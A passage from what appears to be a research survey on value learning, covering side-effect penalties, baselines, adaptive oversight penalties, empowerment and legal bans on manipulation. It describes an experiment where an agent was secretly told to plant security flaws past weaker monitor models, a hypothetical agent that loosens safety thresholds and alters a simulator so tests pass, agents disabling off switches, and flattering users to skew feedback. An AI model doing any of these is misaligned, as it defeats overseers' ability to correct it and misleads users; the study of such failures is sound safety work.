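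A later test can show whether a radiologist was right, but it can't show what an employee wants. Rest may not help either. Zhang and colleagues' simulated experts start every session fresh, but an employee who no longer trusts the assistant won't become honest again overnight. Asking less often only slows the assistant's learning.

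## Penalties for side effects and irreversible change

An answer is most useful before a permanent change, while it can still prevent a mistake. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, worked out how much such an answer is worth in decisions such as whether to build on wild land. Someone who preserves the land can still build on it after learning that it has little value, but someone who builds first can't undo the loss after learning that the land was precious. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value and the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible decision.

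### What it is worth to wait for an answer

Suppose a household assistant can cut down an old tree in its owner's garden. If the owner would rather have more light, this is worth 10 points. If the owner loves the tree, it is worth −8. Both are equally likely, so cutting the tree down now is worth 1 point on average. The assistant could ask first, but the delay reduces whatever it achieves by a tenth. If the owner's answer is right with probability p and the assistant follows it, waiting is worth

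$$0.9\left[\tfrac12\cdot 10\,p-\tfrac12\cdot 8\,(1-p)\right]=0.9\,(9p-4)$$

The quasi-option value is the difference between this figure and the 0.9 points the assistant would get by waiting, learning nothing and cutting the tree down anyway.

| How often the owner's answer is right | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| 90% | 3.69 | 2.79 |
| 60% | 1.26 | 0.36 |
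| 50% | 0.90 | 0 |

Waiting is better than acting at once only if the answer is right more than about 57% of the time. At 50% the answer is useless, and the assistant should ignore it. If the assistant instead assumes that such an answer is always right, it expects 4.5 points from waiting but gets 0.45.

The value of waiting therefore depends on the condition of the person who answers. If the owner is tired and right 60% of the time, asking is worth 1.26 points. If rest would raise that to 90%, waiting a second period before asking is worth about 3.32 points (0.81 × 4.1), despite the extra delay.

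Investment theory has a similar measure, the Dixit–Pindyck option value. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains that quasi-option value measures what learning is worth to someone who preserves the asset, while the Dixit–Pindyck value measures the net benefit of preserving it. In the tree example, with a perfect answer, the quasi-option value is 3.6 points and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 3.5. Only the Dixit–Pindyck value shows whether the assistant should wait, because it subtracts the one point available from acting now.

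The prospect of learning more isn't always a reason for caution. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some standard conclusions need modifying when people can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* shows that the case for flexibility holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases, but can fail when people are very unwilling to shift benefits from one period to another.

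Designers can also reduce the number of irreversible actions. *Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts the actions of language-model agents into those that change nothing, those the agent can undo exactly, those it can only compensate for, and those it can neither undo nor compensate for. It recommends tools that make more actions reversible and workflows that leave irreversible steps until later. For example, an agent might hold an email for an hour before sending it. Asking a user a question may change the user even though it alters no files, so it may not belong with the actions that change nothing.

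### Charging for lost options

To decide about the tree, the assistant needed to know what was at stake. A learner that doesn't yet know what people value can't supply those numbers. A side-effect penalty instead charges the agent for closing off options, whatever they may be worth. At each step, the agent receives

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\lambda\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

where r is the reward for its task, s is the actual state, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far the two differ, and λ sets the price of that difference.

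Krakovna and colleagues used a penalty instead of a ban because some tasks require permanent changes. A robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, but it can walk around a vase. With a suitable λ, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, while the few seconds saved by walking through the vase don't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

The simplest measure is whether the agent can still return to the baseline state. Its weakness is that it penalizes breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. In one test, a box blocks the agent's path. The agent can push the box to the right, where it stays movable, or take a shorter route by pushing it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. It can't exactly reverse either push, because even if it moves the box back from the right, the agent ends up on the wrong side of the box. Both pushes therefore get the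 maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter route.

Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, counts how many states the agent can no longer reach:

$$d(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{z\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s'_t;z)-R(s_t;z),\,0\big)$$

Here R(s; z) measures how easily the agent can get from s to z. It is 1 if the agent is already there, shrinks with each step needed, and is 0 if the agent can never get there. In the version without discounting, the number of steps doesn't matter. A box in the corner rules out every state in which the box is somewhere else, so the penalty is larger than for a box pushed to the right. With this penalty, the agent took the longer route.

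Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure goals instead of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of extra reward functions and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

Q_i is the most reward the agent could collect under extra goal i after taking action a, and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. In the box test, five were enough, even though none of them referred to boxes. Turner and colleagues explain that one kind of damage tends to interfere with many goals. For example, spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor.

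The formula penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, which discourages the agent from disabling its off switch. An agent that disables the switch can pursue nearly every goal better than one that lets people turn it off, so a penalty on losses alone would allow the agent to disable it. The agent must also look far enough ahead when calculating the penalty. With the discount rate used in the tests, comparing the switch's effects only one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for a goal of staying on, when the full difference is 250.

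Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a penalty from a reason to care about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later. The agent receives extra reward for being able to complete a future task, drawn at random from all possible goal states. If the world contains no randomness, the extra reward when the present task ends is

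$$\lambda\sum_i F(i)\,\gamma^{\max(n_i,\,n'_i)}$$

where F(i) is the probability of task i, γ is a discount factor below 1, n_i is the number of steps the task would take from the actual state, and n′_i is the number it would take from the baseline. If the baseline makes a task impossible, the agent gets no credit for it whatever it does. In a world without randomness, this reward creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

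### How the baseline misleads an agent

An agent that compares the world with its starting state has a reason to stop other people's changes, as when it took the sushi away from the customer. This is called interference. The inaction baseline removes that reason but can create another problem, called offsetting. Suppose a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase reaches the end, falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot is penalized for as long as the vase stays intact. The robot can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to avoid further penalties.

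The same could happen with a person. A health app might earn a reward when a user quits smoking. The user would have kept smoking without the app, so the app could reduce its penalty by encouraging them to start again.

Turner and colleagues introduced a stepwise baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, taking the agent's earlier actions as given. The agent receives a penalty for rescuing the vase only once and has no reason to undo the rescue. Their tests changed one part of the method at a time and showed which problem each part prevented.

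| Version | Keeps a crate movable | Avoids hitting a person | Accepts being switched off | Leaves a rescued vase safe | Lets a pallet reach a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise baseline, any change costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stepwise baseline, only losses cost | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inaction baseline, any change costs | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Starting-state baseline, any change costs | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
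| Relative reachability with inaction baseline | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Krakovna and colleagues had meanwhile adopted the stepwise baseline for relative reachability. An action's effects may take time to appear, so their version imagines the agent doing nothing from now on, both from the actual state and from the baseline. It replaces each R in the earlier formula with an average over the states that follow:

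$$\bar R(s;z)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k R(s_k;z)$$

where s_k is the state after k steps of inaction from s. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the penalty then includes the breakage that follows. With this baseline, relative reachability passed the sushi, vase and box tests.

A penalty that compares each action with doing nothing from that point on can still fail, as Krakovna and colleagues showed in 2020 with an agent that has to go to the shop. Opening the front door lets in a wind that will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door again. The agent is penalised for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. After that, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so closing the door doesn't reduce its penalty. A recommender could fail in the same way if it introduced a user to an online group that gradually radicalised them. It would be penalised for the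 introduction, but the penalty would give it no further reason to help the user leave.

For this reason, the 2020 paper goes back to a baseline that starts when the task does, even though this makes offsetting possible again. Whether offsetting is good depends on the task. The agent should close the door it opened, but it shouldn't put the rescued vase back. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers handle this through the task reward, by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact instead of at the moment of rescue. The health app could earn a reward for every day without a cigarette.

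Inaction may be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent is driving along a winding road, doing nothing at any moment would lead to a crash that spills the coffee in the car anyway, so a stepwise penalty doesn't penalize the agent for spilling it. Chance also makes the comparison harder. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a visitor will walk in and break a vase. The agent should leave the visitor alone if they come and keep the vase intact if they don't, so it needs to know which would have happened. A simulator can show this by replaying the same random events without the agent, but nobody can rerun a year of a person's life to find out whether they would have changed their mind anyway.

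### Results beyond the smallest worlds

The 2020 tests compared the future-task reward with a reward for being able to return to the starting state. In levels where the agent had to collect coins without trapping two boxes, the return reward didn't prevent either side effect, because collecting a coin already made it impossible to return. The future-task reward prevented both. Without a baseline, however, the future-task reward made the agent take the sushi every time.

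These exact calculations ran out of memory when the level had three boxes. When a neural network estimated the future rewards instead, the agent caused an average of 1.04 side effects in that level, compared with 3 for an agent without the extra reward.

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility preservation in SafeLife, a game with billions of states in which patterns of cells grow and die. The agent earned a reward for creating or removing certain cells. Its reward ignored changes to green cells, which counted as side effects. The penalty used a single extra goal, which a neural network produced from random exploration.

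On the task where new cells kept appearing at random, the agent with the penalty earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% of the ordinary agent's side effects. On an easier task without random cells, it caused 28% of the side effects and again earned more reward. Results on the other two tasks were weaker. The penalty left about three quarters of the side effects on one task and 63% on the other, where it also reduced the reward. When Turner and colleagues raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

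These results are encouraging for physical damage but less clearly apply to people. A penalty based on random goals can register the destruction of a pattern because the destruction affects many of those goals. Changing someone's opinion of a novel may affect almost none of them, so the penalty could easily miss it.

### A person who has not decided

Consider someone who is undecided and could come to favour A or B. If the world is described by these three conditions, all three are within reach while the person is undecided. Suppose an agent permanently converts them to A. It can no longer reach the undecided condition or B, so without discounting, relative reachability charges

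$$\frac{1+0+1}{3}=\frac23$$

The penalty for converting the person from A to B is the same even if A is a taste for jazz and B is membership of a violent cult. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that people's feedback could be used to weight some states more than others. But in value learning, that feedback may come from the person the agent is influencing.

Suppose the agent flatters the person just before asking what they want, and the effect wears off within the hour. Being flattered is a fourth condition, but the person can still reach every other condition from it, so the penalty for flattery is zero. Discounting by 1% per step raises the penalty to about 0.007, still only a hundredth of the penalty for conversion.

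Flattery can still distort the owner's answer. If it lowers the chance of a right answer about the tree from 90% to 60%, the value of waiting falls from 3.69 points to 1.26. The assistant may then cut down a tree its owner loved, and the penalty for felling it is the same as it would have been after an honest answer. A penalty on irreversible change therefore does little to protect informational integrity, because a temporary disturbance at the wrong moment is enough to make an answer unreliable.

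### Whose options survive

Relative reachability counts what the agent can bring about. In the example, the agent loses an option because it can no longer persuade the person to favour B. The penalty preserves the agent's power to influence the person, which isn't the same as the person's freedom to decide.

Penalizing an assistant for losing options can fail to protect the person's options. Someone who lets an assistant plan every meal may forget how to cook, while the assistant can still produce any meal and so has lost no options. If the assistant instead teaches the person to cook and to question its advice, the person becomes more independent, but the assistant may lose influence and be penalized for it.

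Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise earlier methods for considering only the agent's own future abilities. Their agent receives extra reward according to how well others can do after it finishes. It needs a probability P(V) for each value function V that other people might have, where V(s) is how well someone with those aims can expect to do from state s. One version is meant to discourage harm without rewarding help:

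$$\alpha\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s_{\text{end}}),\,V(s_0)\big)$$

where s₀ is the starting state, s_end is the state in which the agent finishes, and α sets how much it cares about others. Leaving someone worse off than at the start lowers the reward, but leaving them better off doesn't raise it. Another version uses only the lowest V, to protect whoever would do worst. In a related version for agents that work at the same time, an agent has a reason to return a shared tool when it no longer needs it, instead of carrying it around for the whole shift.

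This method comes closer to protecting the person. A designer who doesn't know someone's aims can include many possible aims. But Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the other agents follow fixed policies. The method protects people's ability to get what they want but doesn't cover how they come to want it.

### Does the penalty forbid teaching?

Teaching also changes people permanently. Suppose the undecided person can be uninformed or informed, so that there are four conditions: uninformed, informed, favouring A and favouring B. A good lesson leaves A and B open and rules out only a return to ignorance. If each of the following actions would earn the agent 10 points and λ is 24, relative reachability gives these results:

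| Action | Conditions lost | Penalty | Net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lesson that leaves both views open | 1 of 4 | 6 | 4 |
| A lesson showing that B rests on a mistake | 2 of 4 | 12 | −2 |
| Manipulating the person into favouring A | 3 of 4 | 18 | −8 |

Here the penalty prevents the agent from correcting a serious mistake, though it doesn't forbid teaching in general. Lowering λ to 18 would allow the correction and still prevent the manipulation, but the agent would then manipulate the person if this earned it 14 points instead of 10. No setting of λ separates honest persuasion from manipulation, because the penalty depends on which views remain possible, not on how the person reached them. The penalty on shifts in users' tastes had a similar problem.

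A penalty on every change can further discourage teaching, since a lesson may also increase what the agent and the person can do together. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder desirable change.

### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

So far, designers have had to choose λ in advance. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, a paper from May 2026, let the agent's record determine it. They also replace the extra goals with overseers, which can be smaller AI models or any other source of scores. Each overseer i gives action a a score q_i(s, a). The penalty is the total difference between these scores and the scores for a safe default action a₀, such as doing nothing:

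$$\Delta(s,a)=\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

The agent picks the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. It then learns the loss ℓ, which is 1 if the action was harmful and 0 if not, and updates the penalty:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here α is the rate of harm the designers will accept, and η sets the size of each adjustment. With α at 10% and η at 0.3, a harmful action raises λ by 0.27 and a safe one lowers it by 0.03. Nine safe actions therefore reverse the increase from one harmful action, which keeps the long-run rate of harm at or below 10%.

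Overman and Bayati proved that after t + 1 actions, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where λ̄ is a level of λ at which the agent always chooses the default. The proof adds up all the adjustments. λ can never rise more than one step above λ̄, because the default causes no harm and so λ starts to fall again. That limits how many harmful actions can have pushed it up. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. The overseers needn't be good, provided that they score every other action at least slightly differently from the default. Poor overseers just force the agent to use the default more often.

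The main experiment used 300 real software problems. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a quick, a medium and a thorough solution to each, with the quick one serving as the safe default. Half the time, the agent had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in the thorough solution. Ten overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each saw the proposed code and four random files from the project.

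| Method | Flawed code accepted | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the quick solution | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target of 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target of 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target of 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| Always the thorough solution | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method came close to its targets, but the update rule alone nearly guarantees this, however good or bad the overseers are. A fairer comparison is with random choice, where using the thorough solution for 9% of problems and the quick one for the rest would also accept flawed code about 5% of the time and would solve about 13.5% of the problems. The overseers improved on that by less than one percentage point, or about two problems. The update rule's main advantage is that it adapts. When the share of sabotaged solutions jumped from 20% to 80%, the method accepted flawed code 6.1% of the time against a target of 5%, while a majority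 vote with an adjustable threshold accepted it 18.2% of the time.

In a second experiment, agents played text adventures that involve moral choices. In one game, a target of 10% reduced violations from 30.0% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the game, and separate calls to the same model judged what counted as a violation, so a blind spot in the model could affect both the play and the judging.

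Overman and Bayati also compared their method with attainable utility preservation in a simulated landscape where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The agent with a fixed λ stayed cautious in winter and visited 19 squares, while the agent with an adjustable λ visited 36. The adjustable version earned 70 points and the fixed one 62, at nearly the same overall rate of harm.

The guarantee depends heavily on accurate reports of harm. Random errors in those reports average out, but consistent errors in one direction may not. If users notice and report only 30% of the harm an agent does to them, a 5% target applies only to the reported harm, so the true rate could settle near 17%. If an agent persuades its users that nothing is wrong, λ keeps falling until the agent ignores its overseers.

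Late reports cause a milder problem. If every report can arrive up to D actions late, the bound rises by D/(t + 1). For an assistant that acts 100 times a day and changes its user in ways that take a year to notice, the bound gives no guarantee in the first year. Overman and Bayati also say that the method is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes, since it controls an average and raises λ only after harm has occurred.

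Finally, the default action has to be harmless. In the software experiment, the quick solution never contained a planted flaw. With people, the obvious default is to stop and ask, but questions can tire or influence the person answering. Each reported mistake would then make the agent ask more often, even when the mistake happened because its user was already exhausted.

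## Constraints that can hold before preferences are known

A default action has to be harmless to someone whose wishes the learner doesn't yet know. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows when disaster follows if designers try to avoid this difficulty by making a good first guess at those wishes and having the system pursue it as a fixed goal.

### The danger of a fixed first guess

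In their model, designers give an agent a substitute for the true reward. The agent then learns how its environment works and chooses whatever policy scores best by the substitute. The substitute depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about.

Marklund and colleagues compare two agents that have no information about what people want. A robot that sends random signals to its joints falls over and does little harm, but a very capable robot with a random goal may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Most bad goals are dangerous only when a capable agent pursues them. For example, suppose an agent that manages software for an electricity grid has to reduce outages. Most of the outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

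Let V be the lowest average true reward the designers will accept, and let ε be roughly what a capable agent would achieve with an unrelated goal. Let p be the best chance a capable agent has of bringing about any one particular outcome, averaged over possible environments. To be safe, the substitute must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

$$\frac1p\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{\varepsilon}+(1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

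If V is 0.5, ε is 0.001 and p is one in a million, the designers need about 4 million bits. Getting them takes at least 7.5 million answers from rested people, or 137 million from tired ones, if people choose between two options as accurately as the rested and tired person in the first section.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. A second version lets similar outcomes share a value, and Marklund and colleagues argue that the number of bits required could still be enormous. But their argument uses a special case in which an agent that can't reach one outcome in a group can't reach the others either. If a capable agent could reach some broad group, such as "the lights stay on and nobody is hurt", half the time, the same formula would require only 8 bits. The result therefore explains how a fixed guess can fail without showing that all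 fixed guesses do.

They discuss two remedies. The first is to limit how hard the agent optimises. They prove that some substitute with very little information can then do better than uninformed behaviour, but the proof doesn't show how to find that substitute or where to set the limit. The second, which they leave to future research, is to keep learning what people want while the system acts. The system would then be acting on the same people who have to correct it.

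A constraint used during value learning shouldn't depend on preferences the learner hasn't discovered yet. It should keep the person an accurate source of information about their preferences without forbidding too much useful help.

### Telling the truth

A ban on deception seems to need no knowledge of what someone wants, since the time a train leaves doesn't depend on whether they hope to catch it. Kanwal and Tran express a version of this idea as a formula. If b is a belief that influences someone's preferences, and e(b) measures its factual error, the system must satisfy

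$$\mathbb{E}[e(b_{t+1})]\le e(b_t)$$

at every step and for every such belief. The rule covers factual errors but not moral disagreements. It also rules out true remarks that mislead.

A rule against deceiving the human would stop a cleaning robot from earning a good rating by hiding the mess in a cupboard. It would not stop a system from choosing between equally accurate descriptions, which can still affect what people decide. For example, people made different choices about lung cancer treatment when they were given survival figures rather than mortality figures. The rule also might not stop flattery, which may contain no factual claim.

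Applied literally, the rule also forbids some good teaching. A teacher who compares an atom to a tiny solar system may correct several of a pupil's mistakes while adding a new one. The rule applies to each belief separately, so the corrections can't make up for the new mistake.

### Leaving a way out

Experimenters also have to act before they know how each participant will feel about the study. US federal rules generally require them to explain in advance what will happen and to let people stop at any time without penalty. The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows deception only if the study's value justifies it and no honest method would work. Psychologists must then reveal the deception as early as feasible and let participants withdraw their data. A value learner could follow the same rule by deleting the answers someone gave while it was misleading them and recalculating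 its conclusions without them.

Revealing the truth doesn't always undo the effect. In 1975 the psychologists Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a test of telling real suicide notes from fake ones. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores rated their own ability higher than people given low scores did. A longer debriefing, which explained how such impressions persist, removed most of the effect.

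People can be given a right to leave before almost anything is known about their preferences. This right may also make their answers more honest, since they have less reason to please a system they can leave. But it also changes who is left to answer. Suppose 60 of 100 users like an assistant, and half of the other 40 leave. Approval among the remaining users rises from 60% to 75%, although nobody has changed their mind.

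The right to leave also makes it harder for people to bind themselves. Alice, who told her assistant to refuse her future requests for unhealthy food, wanted a commitment that she couldn't cancel on impulse. If she can cancel it immediately, it gives her little protection, but if she can't, the assistant has to put her earlier wish above her present one. A delay before cancellation takes effect, such as a day, might be a reasonable compromise, but someone still has to choose its length.

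### When someone can't decide yet

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, someone lacks capacity to make a particular decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. The law presumes that adults have capacity, and an unwise choice isn't enough to disprove it. Before treating someone as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help them do so.

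Anyone who then decides for them must act in their best interests. The Act sets out what the decision-maker must do to determine these, rather than listing good outcomes. They must consider whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and when. They must involve the person as far as they reasonably can and consider the person's past and present wishes, especially anything written down while the person had capacity. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would achieve the purpose as effectively.

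A learner could treat an exhausted user similarly, postponing what can wait and choosing reversible actions otherwise. In the old tree example, letting the owner rest first was worth the delay, but in an emergency, waiting may do too much harm.

The Act's rules on research also let someone who can't consent to a study end their part in it by indicating in any way that they want to stop. A learner could likewise accept "stop" from a tired or confused user, but wait for a clearer answer before taking "go ahead" as permission for something permanent.

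Capacity law gives less protection against altered preferences. Bob, whom a system turned into a conspiracy theorist, has no impairment of the mind or brain. He can probably understand information and explain his choices, so the Act would treat those choices as his own.

### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran also propose limiting how far and how fast a system may change someone's preferences. They compare the person's expected preferences θ under the system's policy π with their expected preferences under a baseline policy π₀, where d measures the distance between the two:

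$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),\qquad \sum_t\Delta(t)\le B,\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta$$

B is a total budget, and δ is meant to limit the speed of change. The learner has to estimate how preferences would develop under both policies, but it doesn't need to know which preferences are good.

The formulas have two odd consequences. Because Δ(t) is the whole distance from the baseline at time t, a system could move someone by the full δ in a single step. To limit speed, designers would have to restrict how much the gap grows from one step to the next. The total budget also counts a lasting change again at every step. If a piano lesson permanently raises someone's liking for music by 1 point, it uses up a budget of 100 after 100 steps, even if the system does nothing more.

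Measuring influence by averages can also miss large changes. Suppose an undecided person stands at 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a system is equally likely to turn them into a fanatic at either end. Their expected position is still 50, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would reveal the change.

A strict budget could also forbid help with an addiction. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline without intervention is unsuitable when someone is already on a harmful course, and suggest that designers might compare an educational system with a human tutor. Designers would then have to decide what counts as normal influence in each setting.

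An assistant can also influence people by keeping them as they are. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model assistants that learn their users' values and pull the users back towards what they have learned. Meanwhile, the values that suit society's circumstances keep changing. Suppose these move v units per step. At each step, a user closes a fraction w of the gap between their own values and these, the assistant closes a fraction λ of the gap between its picture of the user and the user's real values, and α measures how strongly it pulls the user back. Without social influence or chance, these rules imply that the user eventually trails behind by

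$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)$$

If w and α are both 0.1 and λ is 0.05, the assistant triples the lag, from 10v to 30v. Users in the model trust an assistant whose picture matches their own values, so they may keep relying on it while both fall behind.

The model assumes that some values suit the circumstances best, which people may dispute, but it shows why the choice of baseline matters. A budget measured from someone's present values would let the assistant keep those values from changing. If the baseline were instead the values the person would have had without the assistant, the lag would count as influence.

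### Increasing what people can do

A learner could instead try to give people more control over their surroundings. Information theory provides a measure of this, called empowerment:

$$\mathcal{E}(s)=\max_{p(A\mid s)} I(A;S_T\mid s)$$

Here A is the sequence of a person's next T actions, starting from state s, and S_T is the state they lead to. The mutual information I measures how many bits the actions reveal about that state. Its maximum over all ways of choosing the actions is called the channel capacity. In a world without chance, it is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone who can reach eight rooms has 3 bits of empowerment, and locking four of them reduces that to 2 bits.

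In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) compared assistants that increase empowerment with assistants that guess people's goals. In one test, four heavy blocks surrounded a simulated person in the centre of a grid, and the assistant could move the blocks.

| Assistant's method | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses between two goals, one of them right | 100% | 2.6 |
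| Guesses between two goals, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
| Treats every square as a possible goal | 50% | 2.3 |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

An assistant that guessed wrongly sometimes pushed a block onto the goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence of its mistake. An assistant that increased empowerment instead avoided this problem but took longer.

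Du and colleagues also asked 20 people to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an automated copilot. The copilot was trained with rewards for successful landings, and one version also received a bonus for states from which ten random simulated flights would end in widely scattered places, a rough substitute for empowerment. The bonus raised the landing rate from 17% to 33%. When it was too large, though, the copilot tended to hover, because a hovering spacecraft has more possible futures than one that has landed. This could prevent the pilot from landing at all.

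*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) calculates empowerment from the person's actual behaviour instead of the best possible behaviour. It proves that, over a long enough horizon, high empowerment guarantees a minimum average reward across possible goals. The proof assumes that the person follows the Boltzmann model, their goal is drawn uniformly from all possible goals, and every state can be reached. Because the guarantee is an average, it does not ensure any level of reward for a person with a particular goal. In one kitchen of a cooking game, the method scored 91, compared with 39 for an assistant that inferred rewards and 69 for one that acted at random, but the human players were simulated.

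The paper also gives a good counterexample. Having a child leaves a family with fewer holidays to choose from, but nobody would want an assistant to discourage people from having children for that reason.

### Useless options and scrambled controls

Having more options doesn't help a person if none of them serve the person's goals. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a person with one of four goals and three steps in which to act. An assistant can give them either controls that can achieve any of the four goals or a board of seven switches that affect nothing they care about.

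With the board, the person can flip one of seven switches or none at each of three steps. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. The useful controls allow only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, because the person reaches one of four goals at one of the three steps or never reaches any. An assistant that maximises empowerment therefore provides the useless switches.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant can also fail if it tries to make the person's behaviour reveal as much as possible about their goal, because it can learn the goal accurately without helping the person achieve it. If a machine serves coffee to people who want tea and tea to people who want coffee, anyone who knows about the mix-up can still work out what each person wanted. In the paper's two-goal example, behaviour reveals 0.9 bits about the goal with either normal or scrambled controls,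 but people achieve their goal 90% of the time with the normal controls and never with the scrambled ones.

In the other direction, if people can achieve each of several distinct goals when they pursue it, the course of events is guaranteed to reveal a minimum amount of information about which goal they have. An assistant that follows this approach needs a list of possible goals but does not need to know which one people have, and the guarantee depends on how good that list is.

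Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest using a related formula to monitor deployed systems. For example, if users with four possible goals achieve the one they pursue 80% of the time, and a typical outcome would satisfy a random goal 25% of the time, their interactions reveal at least 0.96 of a possible 2 bits of information about their goals. But calculating this requires knowing which goal each user was pursuing.

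Helping one person can also disempower another. In the grid worlds of *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), assistants that could push only the boxes next to them disempowered a bystander at a rate of 56% when they maximised a user's empowerment and 61% when they inferred the user's goal. For assistants without a body in the grid, the rates were 31% and 58%.

The most serious problem for value learning is that the empowerment formula contains no preferences. If a system changes what Bob wants without changing what he can do, his empowerment stays the same. Kanwal and Tran therefore say that the measure must also cover how people's beliefs and preferences develop. They would give empowerment more weight when the learner is unsure what someone wants. But a learner that is sure and wrong, like the one that mistook a tired person's answers for a rested person's, would give empowerment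 less weight just when the person needed the protection.

### A legal ban on manipulation

The European Union has made one constraint legally binding. Article 5 of its AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, or that have this effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the techniques also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. It has applied since 2 February 2025. Since August 2025, companies that break it have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

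The ban covers harmful effects as well as harmful aims. In its February 2025 guidelines, the European Commission recognises that a system may learn manipulative techniques because those techniques exploit human feedback, as happened with the simulated therapy chatbots.

A regulator can apply the ban without knowing everything a user wants, but must still judge what the user would otherwise have decided and how serious the harm was. These conditions allow ordinary persuasion and most useful help, but also much of the damage to readings. A chatbot that flatters people just before asking them for a rating probably does no one significant harm, even though the flattery makes the rating much weaker evidence.

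### Does every constraint assume some values?

A ban on deception favors accurate beliefs over comforting ones, and empowerment favors keeping options open over settling down. A critic could say that designers who impose such constraints are filling in the missing preferences with their own. Asking people which constraints they want doesn't obviously help, because their answer is another preference that the system may have influenced.

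Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued in 2022 that recommender systems need information about people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about their own preferences. Someone might welcome a music service that broadens their taste but object to one that makes them want to listen all night. Without it, a system can't distinguish manipulation from a change the person wants.

Meta-preferences make the constraint fit the person, but they don't end the regress. Two of the constraints that Kanwal and Tran base on them could even favour thorough manipulation. One limits conflict between someone's short-term wants, goals, identity and values, and a contented member of a cult may have less of this conflict than most people. The other requires people to endorse the course of events according to the preferences they end up with, which Bob the conspiracy theorist would do. Kanwal and Tran combine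 these two constraints with the limits on influence and factual error, and say their list isn't the only correct one.

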